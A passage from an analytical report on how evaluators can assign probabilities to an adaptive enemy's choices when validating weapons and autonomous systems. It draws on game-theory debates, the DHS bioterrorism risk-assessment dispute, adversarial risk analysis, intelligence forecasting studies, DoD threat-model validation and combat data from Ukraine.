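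The aircraft could fly High until it has twice found a defence prepared against High, then switch permanently to the 3/8 mix. At most two flights would have a success probability of 0.40, compared with 0.65 for the mix, and any other flight before the switch would have 0.90. Over N flights, the aircraft would therefore deliver at least 0.65N − 0.5 loads on average, whichever preparation the enemy uses on each flight. If the prior of 0.1 is right, the second sighting comes after 20 flights on average. The aircraft will have delivered about 17 loads by then, compared with 13 for the mix. If the loads are equally important, the gain of four is worth the risk of losing half a load.

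The rule works only if the flights are far enough apart for each aircraft to learn what earlier ones saw, including any the enemy shot down. With weekly flights, that should be possible. If six aircraft set off at once, they all commit to High before any has seen the defence. Against a defence prepared for High, 2.4 of the six loads arrive on average, compared with 3.9 if each aircraft uses the mix.

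A machine-speed engagement falls between these cases. Software can update the odds in microseconds, but a missile takes seconds to hit or miss, so few results may arrive before the next decision. The enemy may also jam the link that carries the sightings. Nobody on the staff can review a revised estimate within those seconds, so the software being tested has to include the rule for abandoning the prior, and the evaluator has to compute the floor with that rule in place.

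## The dispute over giving an opponent's choices probabilities

A rule for abandoning a prior limits the damage when the prior is wrong, but some theorists have a more basic objection: an enemy's decision may not have a usable probability at all. Testers can fire a fuze repeatedly, whereas the enemy decides only once which route to defend next Tuesday, and bases that decision partly on what it expects the aircraft to do.

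Whether an opponent's choices can have probabilities depends partly on what a probability is. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, defined it as long-run frequency (Larrouy and Lecouteux, 2017, *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*), so a single decision, such as one the enemy will make next Tuesday, has no probability. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage treated a probability as a person's degree of belief, shown by the bets that person would accept. Under his definition, anything can have a probability, including a choice the enemy hasn't made yet.

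### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, applied the second definition to games. In their view, a rational player needs only its own beliefs about what the opponent will do, and it picks the action with the highest expected payoff. In the supply flight, the only belief the planner needs is q, the probability that the enemy prepares against High. The same value of q leads to the same choice of route whether the planner got it by counting past sightings, reading the enemy's doctrine or guessing what the enemy expects.

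Giving an opponent's choices probabilities makes much of ordinary game theory look unnecessary. To Kadane and Larkey, it seemed unimportant whether a game is zero-sum, but more important than before whether it is played once or repeatedly, presumably because repetition lets a player learn. They didn't explain how to form the probabilities. According to Larrouy and Lecouteux, Kadane and Larkey told economists to investigate where priors come from and to look for help in cognitive psychology.

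John Harsanyi, who used enemy types to put probabilities on an opponent's nature but not on its actions, disagreed. In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), he objected that Kadane and Larkey were discarding the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He saw the problem as "how to choose these subjective probabilities in a rational manner".

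The supply flight shows what he meant. Suppose the planner believes that q is 0.1 and therefore flies High. A rational enemy foresees this and prepares against High, so q should have been 1. The planner would then fly Low, the enemy would prepare against Low, and q should have been 0. This cycle stops only at the equilibrium, where q is one half and the aircraft flies High with probability 3/8.

But rationality alone doesn't force the two sides to that point. An enemy can rationally prepare against Low every time if it expects the aircraft to fly Low. It can expect that if it thinks the planner fears a defence prepared against High, and it can find a reason for that fear too. Everyone in this chain of guesses is rational, but some of them are mistaken about each other. In *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998), the philosopher Isaac Levi credits Kadane and Larkey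 with the general point that rational players need not reach an equilibrium. He adds that whether an opponent is rational is an empirical question, like the question of what it wants.

Robert Aumann, who took Harsanyi's side, closed the gap by assuming that the players have a *common prior*, meaning that they start from the same probability distribution and disagree later only because they have seen different things. If each also believes that the other is rational, that the other believes the same of them, and so on, then the only possible value of q in the supply flight is one half. These are strong assumptions to make about two armed forces that hide their equipment from each other. Larrouy and Lecouteux also object that theorists construct such priors backwards from the equilibrium they are meant to explain, so a player can't use them to decide what to do.

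Harsanyi conceded that players don't always expect complete rationality, and claimed only that in those cases game theory can help them "heuristically" to form reasonable expectations. Kadane and Larkey then argued in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983) that researchers often confuse advice about how to decide with claims about how people do decide, and that poor validation of models lets the confusion persist. "Fly High with probability 3/8" is advice in this sense, and it guarantees 0.65 whatever the enemy is like, but "the enemy will prepare against High half the time" is a prediction that may well be false.

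Others looked for a middle way. *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior* (1983) proposed models in which competitors respond both to a rational analysis of their situation and to other factors. A simple version for the supply flight would have the enemy analyse the game with probability w, and so prepare against High half the time, and otherwise follow its old habit of doing so one time in ten. Then

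q = 0.5w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.4w,

which is below one half unless w is exactly 1. By Kadane and Larkey's rule the aircraft should therefore always fly High, even if the planner is 95 per cent sure of facing an enemy who has done the analysis. The expected success is then 0.66, compared with 0.65 for the 3/8 mix. One extra load in a hundred is a poor return for lowering the floor from 0.65 to 0.40, and nothing in the rule itself would alert the planner to that.

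### Terrorists in an event tree

The same disagreement came up in government after the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first assessment of bioterrorism risk in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by the deaths that terrorists might cause with them. DHS adapted its method from nuclear reactor safety studies and built an *event tree*, a diagram in which each event branches into possible outcomes, each with a probability. A path through the tree is a scenario, and multiplying the probabilities along the path gives the scenario's probability.

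A National Research Council committee reviewed this work at DHS's request and published its report in 2008. One chapter, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, describes the tree's 17 stages. Five are chances for the authorities to detect or interrupt the attack. The terrorists decide the other twelve, which include the target, the agent and the means of spreading it. Experts supplied the probabilities for the terrorists' decisions the same way they supplied the others. A typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and would have killed tens of thousands of people.

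The committee called the *exclusive* use of experts' probabilities for terrorist decisions "inappropriate", though it did not object to probability itself. It argued that in a problem this complex, such a probability should be "an output of analysis, not an input". To state one directly, an expert would first have to work through the terrorists' whole decision, from the options to the likely results, and the committee saw no evidence that anyone had done this.

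It also found that each probability depended on earlier stages in the tree but not on what the attack would lead to. If scientists discovered that one of the agents was far deadlier than they had thought, the tree would show more deaths per attack, but the terrorists in it would be no more likely to choose that agent. They also would not react to new defences, although real terrorists can watch a country prepare and change their plans.

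In place of the experts' probabilities, the committee proposed three kinds of model:

- a decision tree that separates the terrorists' choices from chance events, and that an analyst can solve with ordinary commercial software
- a defender-attacker-defender model for allocating defence spending, of the kind that Gregory Parnell, the committee's chairman, and two co-authors compared numerically with the standard method a year later
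- a game-theoretic model that draws the consequences of each pair of choices at random many times, to show how much the results vary

Under the committee's recommendation, the analyst works out the most harmful response terrorists could make to a given set of defences, which gives a deliberately conservative estimate of risk. The committee stressed that this does not require predicting what terrorists will do.

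Five committee members made the same case less convincingly in a journal article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They wrote that experts using the DHS method before September 2001 would have given small probabilities to terrorists choosing the World Trade Center as a target and aircraft as weapons, and that multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. But a small probability isn't a mistake just because the event later happened, and earthquake analysts routinely multiply small probabilities by large losses. A stronger objection to the method is that the terrorists were looking for a plan that the defences didn't cover, so the plan's low estimated probability may have been one reason it worked.

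### The department's reply

In a long response to a draft of the report, DHS (2008) rejected the claim that its assessment ignored the terrorists' intelligence. It said that the analysts who supplied the probabilities had discussed what terrorists want and how they decide, and had accounted for this in their figures. It added that one committee member had argued at a 2007 meeting that this was possible. The reply is fair up to a point, since an expert can think through a whole game and report only the answer. But a reviewer can't check reasoning that nobody wrote down, and the figure doesn't change by itself when the defences do.

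DHS then argued that the proposed alternatives amounted to worst-case planning. They assume that terrorists know which choices will do the most harm, but even the US government, after a decade of modelling, couldn't always predict the consequences of a biological attack. A realistic model would need data on the consequences that terrorists *expect*, which nobody had. DHS added that terrorist groups have complex aims that are hard to express as a single quantity to maximise.

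Both sides have a point, because they wanted the model for different purposes. An attacker who misjudges the consequences can't do more damage than one who judges them perfectly, so the committee's figure is a valid upper limit on the harm from the attacks in the model. An approval decision can rest on such a limit. But the limit may mislead when used to rank 28 agents, which is what the White House had asked for, because the agent that would do the most harm if a flawless attacker used it may be one that no real group could handle.

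DHS also commissioned a defence of its general approach. In a note attached to the reply, Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2008) accepted that the probabilities of attack are "by far the hardest to assess" of all the inputs, and that they change with the defences. But they argued that every probability depends on some state of knowledge, whether it concerns terrorism, floods or reactor failures. An analyst can estimate the probabilities for today's defences and revise them when the defences change. Comparisons are also easier to make than absolute estimates. Many people who couldn't put a number on a radiological attack would still agree that it is more likely than a nuclear one, because it is easier to carry out.

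The letter that came with the note reports a poll of seven specialists in risk and decision analysis. Five agreed that event trees and probabilistic risk analysis are useful for analyzing terrorism risk. The other two had reservations about using these tools exclusively, but wanted to add other methods rather than replace them. The poll shows that the disagreement was narrow, since the committee had also objected to exclusive use and DHS was already planning to try some of the committee's methods. It doesn't show that DHS had used the tools well, because the seven weren't necessarily familiar with the 2006 assessment.

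Ezell, von Winterfeldt and colleagues developed the defence in a longer article in 2010. Brown and Cox criticised this style of analysis in 2011 with their examples of attackers who do research before they strike. Re-estimating the probabilities whenever the defences change doesn't address those examples, because the attacker changes its mind due to something it has learned privately, and the defender sees no change that would prompt a new estimate.

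Validation raises a further problem for Ezell and von Winterfeldt's approach. An intelligence officer may be right that the enemy prepares against High one time in ten, given how supply flights operate today. But the evaluator of a new aircraft needs the probability that will apply once the aircraft is in service and flying High every day, under conditions that approving it would create.

### Solving the enemy's problem many times

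In 2009, David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks published a method called *adversarial risk analysis*. It produces the probabilities of the enemy's actions as an output, as the committee had asked, but still treats them as the analyst's own beliefs, as Kadane and Larkey did. The analyst writes down the enemy's decision as the enemy might see it, puts probability distributions on whatever is unknown about the enemy's aims and beliefs, and repeatedly solves the enemy's problem with values drawn from those distributions. The probability of each action is the share of runs in which the enemy picks it.

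Take again the enemy who has to move a battery away from a city to prepare against High. Let c be the cost of the move to the enemy, which was fixed at 0.4 in the earlier example. Let p be the probability with which the enemy expects the aircraft to fly High. The enemy then compares

- 0.8 − 0.4p + c, if it prepares against High
- 0.5 + 0.4p, if it prepares against Low

and picks the smaller. It prepares against High when p is greater than 0.375 + 1.25c. The analyst knows neither quantity, so let c be equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.4, and p anywhere from 0 to 1. Four of the many draws might be:

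| Expected chance of High (p) | Cost of moving the battery (c) | Result if prepared against High | Result if prepared against Low | Enemy prepares against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.86 | High |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.78 | High |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.74 | Low |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.62 | Low |

Over many draws, the enemy prepares against High in 37.5 per cent of cases. With q = 0.375, the aircraft should fly High, and its expected success is 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.375, or about 0.71.

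This method lets a reviewer see and dispute each assumption, which is harder when an officer is asked for q directly. It also partly answers the DHS complaint about missing data, because the analyst puts a distribution on what the enemy believes instead of assuming that the enemy knows the truth. The reasoning also shows which facts matter. The aircraft should fly High if the battery's average cost to the enemy is above 0.1, and Low if it is below. Intelligence officers can at least use evidence to argue about the value of defending a city.

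Anyone who reasons in someone else's place, as this method requires, may wrongly assume that the other person thinks as they do. Larrouy and Lecouteux cite experiments in which people make this mistake, although their own theory of beliefs is built on such mental simulation. If the enemy's commander follows a rule such as "always cover the route we lost last time", a model in which the enemy minimises expected deliveries will give the wrong q, however many draws the computer makes.

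### Beliefs about beliefs

In the calculation above, p stands for the enemy's belief about the aircraft, and the analyst treated p as completely uncertain. A thoughtful enemy would form a better belief by modeling the planner's decision. To do that, it would need the planner's belief about the enemy, which depends on the enemy's belief about the planner, and so on without end.

The analyst can carry the reasoning further, but the answer doesn't settle down:

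| Enemy's reasoning | q | Best route | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no idea which route the aircraft will take | 0.375 | High | 0.71 |
| Has worked out the row above and expects High | 1 | Low | 0.80 |
| Has worked out both rows above and expects Low | 0 | High | 0.90 |
| Has worked out all three rows and expects High | 1 | Low | 0.80 |

After that, the last two rows repeat forever. The forecasts have risen from 0.71 to 0.80 and 0.90, although the analyst has learned nothing new about the enemy. The extra confidence comes from assuming that the enemy reasons exactly one level below the planner.

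Analysts can end the regress in several ways. They can stop after a level or two and put a broad distribution on whatever belief comes next, as in the first row. They can also spread probability over the levels. With equal weights on the first three rows, q is about 0.46 and the aircraft should fly High, for an expected success of 0.67. Finally, they can assume an equilibrium, which is Harsanyi's answer and brings q back to one half. Each option replaces the original prior with another assumption about how the enemy thinks. The new prior may be easier to discuss, but the route still depends on it.

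### Too little evidence for one distribution

Perhaps the evidence doesn't support any single value of q. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a decision rule for this case. The decision-maker holds a set C of priors, judges each strategy by its lowest average over the set, and picks the strategy for which that lowest average is highest:

maximise over s the minimum over μ in C of Σ μ(e) · P(s, e).

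The usual argument for such a rule is a puzzle about two urns. The first contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the second contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single prior can explain this, because it would have to give both red and black a probability below one half in the second urn. A set of priors can, because the worst prior in the set for each colour gives that colour a probability below one half.

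Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from a few conditions on a person's preferences. The main one is that the person never considers a hedge, meaning a mixture of two options they find equally good, worse than either option alone. The 3/8 mix is such a hedge.

Unlike averaging, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can take account of doubt about a probability. This bears on the 2006 assessment, for which DHS asked its experts for a whole distribution over each probability. The National Research Council's committee showed that this was wasted effort, since only the average affects the overall forecast. An officer who is sure that q is 0.1 and an officer who thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2 both forecast a 0.85 chance for a single High flight. Under the rule, the second officer's doubt would lower the score for flying High to 0.80 if both 0 and 0.2 are in the set.

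Schmeidler also proposed a related theory in which a person's probabilities need not add up to 1. Jorn Rothe has applied it to games in which the players can't assume that the others are rational. Suppose the evidence supports a weight of 0.1 for a defence prepared against High and 0.6 for one prepared against Low, but doesn't show how to divide the other 0.3. For each strategy, the planner assigns the 0.3 to whichever preparation is worse for that strategy. Flying High then scores 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.70, and flying Low scores 0.53. In this example, letting q be anything from 0.1 to 0.4 gives the same result.

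The rule reduces to Kadane and Larkey's when the set contains a single prior, and to the worst-case game, with a value of 0.65, when it contains every possible prior. Between these extremes, the set is supposed to be larger when the evidence is thinner, but Gilboa and Schmeidler did not say how to derive a set from evidence. A set that includes one half brings no gain over the worst case, so the dispute over q becomes one over where the set should end.

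### What a validator may claim

Applied to the supply flight, these positions support quite different statements in an approval file:

| Position | What the validator may claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Kadane and Larkey | "We believe that q is 0.1. Given that belief, flying High is our best choice, and we expect 0.85." | The planners really hold this belief and have applied it consistently. The 0.85 also requires the belief to be accurate. |
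| Harsanyi | "A rational enemy who understands the game as we do will hold us to 0.65." | Both sides are rational and know what to expect of each other. |
| The 2008 committee | "If we fly Low, even an enemy who sees our route first can't push success below 0.50." | The model includes everything the enemy can do. |
| Adversarial risk analysis | "Given our assumptions about its costs and expectations, the enemy prepares against High 37.5 per cent of the time, and flying High succeeds with probability 0.71." | The distributions are sound, and the enemy reasons as the model assumes. |
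| A set of priors | "Flying High succeeds with a probability of at least 0.70, as long as q is between 0.1 and 0.4." | The true q lies within the range on every flight. |

A reviewer can check the first claim for consistency, but it describes the planners more than the enemy. The first, fourth and fifth claims also lead to the same action, flying High every time, which has a worst-case value of only 0.40. The other two figures need weaker assumptions than the positions behind them make. Both are worst-case values in the model, so they hold as minimums even if the enemy is irrational or never sees the route.

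## Where numbers for a secret enemy could come from

An officer who sets q, the probability that the enemy prepares against High, at 0.1 or between 0.1 and 0.4 needs evidence that someone else can check. The evidence could come from measurements of ordinary behaviour, intelligence forecasts, official threat models, combat records, theories of how attackers choose, or simulation. The same three questions apply to each source: what people actually measured, whether the future enemy belongs to the population they measured, and whether the enemy can change the number on purpose.

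### Aircraft that were not trying to collide

Civil aviation has an unusually well-supported model of how other people behave. ACAS X warns pilots of an impending collision and advises them to climb or descend. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that its designers set the problem up as an MDP in which the pilot's own aircraft makes the decisions and the other aircraft, the *intruder*, is part of chance. At each step the intruder's acceleration is drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, so it is as likely to accelerate upwards as downwards. A computer works backwards from the moment of collision and stores the expected result of every possible advisory in a table, which the system consults in flight.

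Engineers test the collision-avoidance system ACAS X on far more encounters than anyone could fly. They generate these with an *encounter model*, a probability model of how aircraft behave close to one another. For the main US models, researchers took nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, picked out the encounters, and fitted two linked sets of probabilities. One set describes how an encounter begins, and the other describes how it develops from moment to moment. On large sets of simulated encounters, near mid-air collisions were 17 to 54 per cent less likely with ACAS X than with the older system, TCAS, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

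These probabilities are well supported because next year's air traffic will look much like last year's, and no pilot gains anything by making the model wrong. When two aircraft both carry the system, they even cooperate. One sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb" so that they move apart.

None of this carries over to an enemy, because the radar tracks show what *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) calls "typical aircraft behavior", and typical aircraft don't chase each other. Suppose, for simplicity, that an intruder moves up or down each second with equal probability. A hostile drone that steers towards its target for 20 seconds follows one sequence out of 2²⁰, so the MDP assigns that pursuit a probability of about one in a million. In a stochastic game, the enemy can choose the pursuit, so the analysis gives it full weight.

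The best manoeuvre also changes if the intruder is a pursuer rather than an aircraft moving at random. Katz and colleagues show a simplified version of the system's strategy for two aircraft in level flight. If the intruder is still some way off and at nearly the same height, the system waits to issue an advisory until it is clear whether the intruder will end up above or below. Waiting works against random movements because they usually take the intruder clearly above or below, but a pursuer would stay level until it was too late to escape.

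Encounter models are still the right tool for civilian aircraft near a weapon. The same kind of measurement works for the weapon's own side. For example, the ACAS X model includes a probability distribution for pilots' response times, which researchers can measure in a simulator.

### Forecasts by intelligence analysts

In the supply flight, the 0.1 came from intelligence officers, so it matters how accurate such officers' estimates are. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts.

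A Canadian unit is an exception. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts attached a probability to most of their forecasts, on a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10. For example, they gave a probability of one in ten that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Two experts from outside the unit established what had happened. Mandel and Barnes kept 1,514 forecasts after removing those without a number, those with an unclear outcome and a few others.

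The analysts did very well:

- In 94 per cent of cases, their probability was on the correct side of one half.
- Their forecasts explained 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 per cent for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.
- Senior analysts separated events that happened from events that didn't somewhat better than junior ones.
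- Their main fault was underconfidence. The probabilities were off by about 13 percentage points on average, mostly because they were not close enough to 0 or 1.

In a much larger forecasting tournament, 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports that some people were consistently better than others, and that training in probability and working in teams were associated with better forecasts. An intelligence officer's probability therefore shouldn't be dismissed as a guess.

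Both studies concern world politics, however. They didn't test whether analysts can estimate the range of a radar or the number of missiles in a battery from photographs, intercepted signals and captured parts. Such estimates could be more or less accurate than political forecasts. A ministry could find out by comparing the measured range of each missile it captures with the range its analysts had estimated.

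Enemy tactics are even harder to forecast. An evaluator needs conditional forecasts, of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely", because a new aircraft may change what the enemy does. These made up 15 per cent of the 3,881 judgements in the Canadian unit's reports, but Mandel and Barnes left them out of their study. The forecasts they did study were also unlikely to influence the events being forecast, such as a government's decision to go to war. An air-defence commander, however, gains by doing what the other side's analysts think unlikely.

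Even the analysts' underconfidence could mislead an evaluator. Mandel and Barnes found a formula that moved the forecasts towards 0 or 1 and cut the average error from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. It turns a forecast of 0.1 into about 0.008, which becomes 0 on the unit's own scale. With q at 0, the forecast for flying High every time rises to 0.90 and the enemy's best reply disappears from the calculation. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations not to make their forecasts more extreme without first studying their own record.

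An evaluator also cannot assume that an estimate is sound just because the analysts followed approved procedures. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) argues that respected insiders established many of these procedures without systematic tests, and that some of the procedures may make analysis worse.

### How the Pentagon validates threat models

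Testers call a physical or digital imitation of an enemy weapon a *threat surrogate*. Under *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) makes the final decision on whether a model of a foreign force is valid. Validation here means measuring how accurately a model represents the real world for a specific use, so a radar model may be valid for testing a jammer but not for planning a route.

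A joint office of the DIA and DOT&E, the Pentagon's directorate for operational testing, does much of the detailed work. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)* describes what the office did in fiscal year 2025. Its analysts and engineers gather intelligence about foreign weapons, help acquire foreign equipment, and oversee the comparison of each surrogate with the real system that troops would meet. They supported 14 validation efforts, including work for the F-35 and B-21 aircraft, and finished more than 50 detailed models that can respond to electronic warfare during a simulated engagement. The office's database lists over 2,000 threat representations, targets, models and pieces of foreign equipment.

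The Department of Defense manual *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) forbids testers to validate a model with the data used to build it. For conditions without live data, testers may use expert review, more detailed models or an analysis of how sensitive the results are to each input. But the manual warns that missing data may prevent a model's approval for those conditions.

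If a ministry owns a captured radar, its engineers can compare the surrogate with that radar. Otherwise they can compare it only with what intelligence officers believe about the radar, and any mistake in that belief passes into the surrogate. The surrogate may still be good enough to support a range of values, such as a detection distance of 40 to 50 kilometres.

The manual divides uncertainty into two kinds. Statistical uncertainty comes from random effects and shrinks as testers collect more samples. The manual attributes non-statistical uncertainty to "unknown but constant errors". An enemy's decisions, such as whether to prepare against High, fit neither kind, because more samples help only while the enemy keeps its habits, and the error isn't constant if the enemy changes them.

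In practice, test rules deal with a secret enemy by listing threats. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, the test plan for a major US weapon must show how testers will demonstrate performance against the threats and countermeasures named in a validated threat document. Under older guidance in DOT&E's *Threat Representation*, tests should adequately represent enemy tactics as well as equipment. Directive 3000.09 doesn't specify whether "expected" countermeasures are a list or a forecast, but these test documents are closer to a list. They give better grounds for including an enemy action in the game than for assigning it a probability.

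### What happened to the numbers in Ukraine

Combat records describe a real enemy that is trying to win, but two cases from Ukraine suggest that such records can quickly go out of date.

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself by satellite navigation. In written testimony to Congress in March 2024, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, said its success rate fell from 70 per cent when Ukraine first used it to 6 per cent six weeks later, because Russian forces had adapted their jamming. The Washington Post reported in May 2024, from confidential Ukrainian assessments, that the rate had dropped below 10 per cent, but over months rather than six weeks, and that Ukraine had stopped using the shell in 2023.

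The original 70 per cent was the success rate against an enemy that was not yet jamming effectively, but an evaluator might have taken it for a measured physical probability, like a fuze's failure rate. In a game model, the 70 per cent and the 6 per cent belong in different columns of the table, and the enemy chooses the column.

The second case concerns the American Patriot system, which Ukraine uses against Russian ballistic missiles. In August 2025, the US inspector general overseeing aid to Ukraine published an assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to the assessment, Russia had improved its missiles so that they could manoeuvre instead of following a normal ballistic path, and Ukraine was struggling to use Patriot consistently against them. Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles in an attack on 28 June, and shot down or suppressed seven of 13 on 9 July. In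 October, the Financial Times reported that the interception rate for ballistic missiles had fallen from 37 per cent in August to 6 per cent in September, according to Ukrainian air force data compiled by the Centre for Information Resilience.

The missiles' new flight paths are better evidence of adaptation than the interception rates. With so few missiles, "one of seven" is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 to 58 per cent, and "seven of 13" with one from 25 to 81 per cent. These ranges overlap, so the difference between the attacks could be luck. Interception rates also fall when a defender runs short of interceptors or the attacker aims at less protected places.

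Combat records are most useful as evidence of what an enemy can do. An enemy that has jammed satellite navigation once can do it again, so jamming belongs in the model even if the enemy has used it on only a few days. The share of days with jamming is much weaker evidence of how often the enemy will jam in future, because its commander can change that with an order.

### Models of how attackers choose

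Analysts can also predict the enemy's choices from its aims. Ho and colleagues note that in military games, the payoffs usually depend on the value of the targets and resources and the priority of the objectives. In a *security game*, a defender commits to a random schedule of patrols, and an attacker who has studied the schedule picks the target that suits it best.

ARMOR, a program for Los Angeles International Airport, has used this idea since 2007 to randomise vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. As in Harsanyi's approach, it assigns a prior probability to each of several attacker types but lets each type choose the best target against the schedule. Security experts supplied the values of the targets.

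PROTECT, which the US Coast Guard began to use for patrols in the port of Boston in 2011, assumes an attacker who sometimes makes mistakes. It relies on a model called *quantal response*, in which the attacker chooses option e with probability

exp(λ · U(e)) / Σ exp(λ · U(e′)), summed over all options e′,

where U(e) is the payoff that option e brings the attacker. If λ is zero, the attacker picks at random. As λ grows, the attacker picks the best option more and more reliably.

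Researchers have tested quantal response on volunteers who played a computer game, choosing which of eight guarded gates to attack for small sums of money. Defences computed with the model did better against these players than defences that assumed perfect rationality. This is better evidence than a guess because real people were responding to a real schedule, but they were not terrorists or air-defence officers, and they had little at stake. PROTECT's designers had no record of attacks on the port from which to estimate λ, so they relied on the judgement of Coast Guard experts. The Coast Guard also had a team play the attackers and judge the patrols before and after the change. The team found the new patrols a better deterrent, but its judgement, like the experts', reflected the defenders' idea of an attacker.

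In the supply flight, let the enemy's payoff be the probability that the delivery fails. If the aircraft always flies High, quantal response gives:

| λ | Enemy prepares against High | Success if always High | Success with the 3/8 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.40 | 0.65 |

No other mix beats the 3/8 mix either. If the aircraft flies High with probability p, preparing against High rather than Low gains the enemy x = 0.8p − 0.3, and the aircraft's average success is

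0.65 + x(0.5 − q).

Under quantal response, q is above one half when x is positive and below one half when x is negative. The second term is therefore never positive, and the defender gains nothing by modelling the enemy's mistakes. This result depends partly on the payoffs in this table. A completely careless enemy chooses each preparation half the time, which in this game is also the enemy's best mix. In games where the two differ, a defender with the right λ could do better than the game value.

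*Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) applies security games to something closer to an autonomous weapon. Drones defending a city try to destroy attacking drones before they can strike again. The defender commits to a randomised plan that responds to what the defender sees, and the attacker chooses the best flight paths and targets against that plan. The largest city map has about 277,000 points, so the algorithm first groups them into neighbourhoods. It then solves a game between one attacker and one defender in each neighbourhood, and uses the results to decide how to spread the defending drones among the neighbourhoods.

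The study uses the maps of 80 real cities, but most of its numbers for the enemy are assumptions. A computer drew the value of each neighbourhood at random from one of two standard distributions. For six cities, experts provided the values. The study also assumes that the defender knows how many drones are coming, how many strikes each can make and how long its battery lasts, and that the defender can follow each drone after its first strike.

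Mutzari and colleagues tested how much the values matter by changing them slightly, and the defender's results changed in proportion. This suggests that small errors have small effects, but the test doesn't cover an attacker who wants something different from what the experts supposed, or one whose batteries last twice as long. Like ARMOR, the study derives the attacker's decisions from the attacker's payoffs instead of assigning them probabilities, so an analyst who doubts the payoffs should make the game zero-sum.

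### Simulated enemies

Simulation can supply as many observations as needed. If a simulated commander prepares against High in 100,000 of a million runs, the 95 per cent interval for q is 9.94 to 10.06 per cent. That is far narrower than any interval a record of a real enemy could give, but it applies only to the simulated commander.

If programmers wrote the commander's rules, the 10 per cent reflects what they think a commander does. If officers played the enemy in a war game, it reflects how those officers play, and they probably trained at their own side's academies. If a program learned to play the enemy by practising against the weapon's software, the figure reflects tactics that work in that simulator for a program with those goals and that training. The Go programs that lost to specially trained attackers had practised almost entirely against copies of themselves.

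The same applies to the AI-driven threat models that DOT&E's threat office is developing, which are meant to represent enemy electronic warfare that adapts during an engagement. They should make better test opponents than fixed imitations. But if such a model jams in three runs out of ten, testers still don't know how often the real enemy would jam.

Simulation is better suited to finding enemy actions that a modeller has overlooked. *Adaptive Stress Testing* uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to search for likely failures of ACAS X. Looking for likely failures makes sense for civil aircraft because the encounter model describes how real pilots fly. Against an enemy, testers should look for the most damaging action that the enemy's equipment allows, then add it to the game. The simulated enemy doesn't have to represent any particular enemy's behaviour,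 as long as a real enemy could take the same action.

### How much thirty sightings are worth

Direct observation of the enemy's preparations is the most relevant evidence for q. Suppose analysts have seen the defence 30 times, and it was prepared against High three times. The estimate of q is 10 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 27 per cent. If q were at the upper end, the probability of three or fewer such sightings in 30 would be only 2.5 per cent.

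Flying High every time succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.5q, so an upper end of 0.27 gives a guarantee of about 0.77. Other records give:

| Sightings | Prepared against High | 95% interval for q | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3% to 56% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.3% to 45% | 0.68 |
| 30 | 3 | 2% to 27% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 10 | 5% to 18% | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8% to 12% | 0.84 |

If the record shows two in ten, the interval includes one half, the enemy's best mix, so the record adds nothing to the 0.65 that the aircraft can guarantee without it. A record of one in ten adds only 0.03, and only if the aircraft always flies High, which means giving up its own mix and the 0.65 that the mix guarantees against any enemy.

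The calculation assumes that the sightings are independent. Thirty daily photographs of a battery that moves every ten days show only about three decisions. Even if the battery had not been prepared against High in any of the three, the upper end would be 71 per cent, and the guarantee would fall back to 0.65. The calculation also assumes that the sightings are a fair sample, which they may not be if the enemy knows when a satellite passes overhead and can choose what it photographs.

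The calculation also assumes that the enemy doesn't change. At one sighting a week, it takes about seven months to collect 30, and the enemy may change its habits in that time. By Patt's account, Excalibur's success rate fell from 70 to 6 per cent in six weeks. An analyst could use only the last six weeks of sightings, but the estimate would be too imprecise to be of much use. Even if all six sightings showed a defence prepared against Low, the upper end for q would be 46 per cent and the guarantee 0.67.

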